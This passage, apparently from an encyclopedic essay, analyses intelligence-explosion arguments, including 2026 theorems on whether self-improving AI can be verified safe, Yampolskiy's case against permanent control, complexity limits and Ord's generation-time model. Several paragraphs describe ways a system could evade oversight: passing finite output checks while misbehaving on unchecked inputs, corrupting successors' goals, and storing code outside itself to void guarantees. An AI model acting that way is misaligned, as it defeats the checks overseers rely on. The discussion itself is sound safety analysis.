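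Some changes of goal would stop the growth. A system might rewrite itself so that it always receives the highest possible reward without doing anything, which researchers call wireheading. Yampolskiy has concluded that rational self-improving machines above a certain capacity will do this. If they all did it early enough, there would be no intelligence explosion. But when several lines of machines compete, any whose goals still reward greater ability will keep improving after the others wirehead and drop out of the competition.

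The brittleness argument therefore works only if the damage is to the system's ability to improve. Losing the original goals often doesn't damage that ability, and the loss can even spread as the system improves. Toby Ord (2026) warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that one AI with the wrong goals could deliberately corrupt every AI that comes after it.

### The 2026 theorems on unverifiable alignment

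The June 2026 paper by Gumbau Mezquita is about safety guarantees, and none of its theorems implies that a system's capability would stop growing. Half of the paper covers systems that do not change. It applies Rice's and Gödel's theorems to systems with unlimited inputs, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem to guarantees that must cover every possible finite configuration. A program can check a single finite system, but the check may be PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows moderately with the problem's size.

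Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no verifier can be always right, complete and fast at once. The claim about speed applies to the worst cases and assumes that PSPACE-hard problems have no fast solution, as most computer scientists believe. Gumbau Mezquita also notes that some safety requirements may be easy to check.

The main theorem of the dynamic half makes several assumptions about the mechanical rule that turns each program into its successor. The successor's behavior must depend only on the old program's behavior, not on how the old program's code was written. The rule must turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A program that never outputs anything must count as unsafe, and so must its successor. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the program and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe.

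Gumbau Mezquita infers that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will have a safe successor, but the paper's own example shows that this does not follow. In the example, a program is safe if it halts on every input, and the rule produces successors that halt on no input except possibly 0. No successor is safe, so the answer for any program known to be safe is "no". The question in the theorem is undecidable only because no algorithm can always tell whether the current program is safe.

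Under some other rules, the question is undecidable even for safe programs. For example, one rule produces a successor that searches for an input on which the old program outputs 0 and halts only if it finds one.

The paper also wrongly infers that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. Suppose the rule adds 1 to all of a program's outputs, but turns any program that outputs 0 on input 0 into one that never halts. This rule meets all the theorem's assumptions. If the first program outputs 1 on every input, its successor always outputs 2, the next always outputs 3, and so on. The behaviour changes every time, yet a very short proof shows that every version halts on every input.

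A further theorem concerns practical tests in which a checker examines a finite number of outputs each round and approves the system if they are all correct. It shows that some system can pass every round while misbehaving on inputs the checker does not examine. The proof gives the system advance information about which inputs will be checked, so unpredictable test inputs would make this trick much harder to use. The theorem also covers only checkers that look at outputs, whereas a proof about a program's code can cover infinitely many inputs at once.

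Gumbau Mezquita accepts that several kinds of guarantee remain possible. Engineers can check one finite system at one moment, although this may take too long. They can permanently certify a system whose behaviour no longer changes. They can restrict a system to a small set of permitted changes, in which case the main dynamic theorem may not apply. They can also make a system pause after each change until a checker has approved the new version. Otherwise, the new version will act for a while without a certificate.

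These measures reduce speed or rule out some possible improvements. According to the paper, no general theorem can settle whether a particular system will ever become unsafe without its checkers detecting it, because the answer depends on the system.

### Yampolskiy's argument about permanent safety

Gumbau Mezquita took the term "unverifiability" from Yampolskiy, who used it more loosely for the limits on checking proofs, software and intelligent agents. Yampolskiy's *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) applies the idea to its own argument, which it says is "certainly not guaranteed to be correct, but probably is". By the same standard, someone could have good reason to trust a successor without a guarantee.

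In a podcast interview, Yampolskiy compared the permanent control of superintelligent AI to a perpetual motion machine. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out the reasoning in detail. A guarantee of permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more, even as it kept learning, changing itself and dealing with hostile people. A mistake that led to human extinction could not be corrected. Formal verification can approach certainty but never reach it. A self-modifying system could also store part of its code outside itself, which would undermine any guarantee about the system.

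None of this implies that self-improvement would fail. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* lists Löb's theorem and accumulated bugs among the possible obstacles, but Yampolskiy concludes that we are probably so far from the upper limits on computation that a successful self-improving system would still look superintelligent to us. In the interview, the lack of guarantees is a reason to fear such a system.

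The comparison with perpetual motion goes too far, because no theorem rules out every safe self-improving system the way physics rules out every perpetual motion machine. Software can also contain many bugs without being dangerous. The survival arithmetic supports Yampolskiy's view better. If AI had a constant 0.1% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe each year, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving a century and almost no chance of surviving 10,000 years. Backups of the software would not help after such a catastrophe. People would have to keep lowering the yearly risk to be safe in the long run, but they would not need to prove that it was zero.

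### Whether computational complexity would slow the process

Undecidability is about what a program can do with unlimited time. Computational complexity theory is about how quickly the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, so it is more directly relevant to the speed of self-improvement.

Chalmers had suggested that people might create AI by an "extendible method", one they could easily improve to get more intelligent systems. In a 2012 reply, the computer scientist Drew McDermott argued that no such method exists if P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. If they do, no program can solve the hardest problems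 in NP, called NP-complete, in polynomial time.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied that McDermott had set too strict a requirement for an extendible method. In his version, each improved program must solve in polynomial time every problem up to a certain size in an NP-complete class. An intelligence explosion only requires programs that vastly outperform humans, who cannot solve all those problems either. Muehlhauser reported that McDermott agreed with this reply. The reply does not resolve McDermott's other objection, that Chalmers had not shown that any existing method could be extended far enough.

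The writer Gwern Branwen answers a broader version of the argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. In this version, important problems become so hard as they grow that a better AI could solve only slightly larger ones, and would therefore have only a slight advantage over people. Gwern's replies include the following:

- Complexity results often concern exact solutions in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is famously hard in this sense. Yet researchers have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly, and by 2007 had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the best possible length.
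- Two systems that face the same growth in difficulty can still differ enormously in speed, because of better code, better chips or more computers.
- Small advantages compound. In 2016 the best chess program's rating gave it an expected score of about 94% per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If no games were drawn, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.
- Training a human champion takes many years, but copying a trained program takes almost no time. Large numbers of human-level AIs could transform society even if none could solve a harder problem than a person can.

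Gwern also discusses the technology writer Ramez Naam, who argued by analogy that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it might only be able to design an AI 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern points out that the AI could do better by copying itself. In a more sensible version of Naam's model, each further gain in intelligence takes more computing power than the last. Progress then slows down if computing power is fixed, but it may not if the AI can keep obtaining more.

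Computational complexity can still severely limit progress on some tasks. If a task of size n takes 2^n steps, a computer a thousand times faster can increase the largest n solvable in the same time by only about 10. An AI that depended on exact solutions to many such tasks would improve slowly. There is no evidence that designing a better AI is a task of this kind.

### How long each generation takes

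*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concentrates on what Ord calls the generation time, the time taken to go once around the feedback loop. Economists often model growth with the equation

rate of growth in capability = k × (capability)^r

In the model, capability reaches infinity at a finite date if r is above 1. Ord does not think real growth would become infinite, and says the model would stop fitting before then. The equation also assumes that improvements feed back continuously, whereas real AI systems have to be designed, built or trained before they can help with the next round.

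If improvement comes in separate generations, capability can become infinite by a certain date only if infinitely many generations fit in before it, so the generation times must shrink fast enough to have a finite total. If they are 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/4 year and so on, they total two years, and capability becomes infinite by then even if every generation adds the same amount. If every generation takes at least a month, capability stays finite at every date, however quickly the gains increase.

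Ord thinks there is probably a minimum generation time. Some improvements, such as changes to the code around a model, take seconds, but they soon run out if nothing else changes. Training a new model takes months, and new methods of making chips can take decades. AI could shorten all of these times without bringing them close to zero. Growth might then speed up as AI takes over the research, continue for a while at a fast exponential rate, and level off at some limit set by hardware, algorithms, data or intelligence itself.

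Demanding guarantees would slow self-improvement partly because checking each new version takes time. Suppose each generation improves some measure of capability by 30% and takes a month, half of which is spent on safety checks. The measure would rise about 23-fold in a year. Without the checks, there would be 24 generations a year and the measure would rise more than 500-fold, so a developer in a race would have a strong reason to skip the checks. If the checks also had to become stricter with every change, generation times might grow instead of shrinking.

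It would be hard to tell from early results whether growth would reach infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that monthly growth could rise from 10% to 20% to 30% and continue in that pattern forever without reaching infinity, even though the early months might look as if it would. Rough measurements of capability cannot determine what happens many generations later, so Ord suggests that AI companies might have to report their generation times.

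Growth can be dangerous without approaching infinity. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would take a year, and people would have a tenth of the time to notice problems and respond to them.
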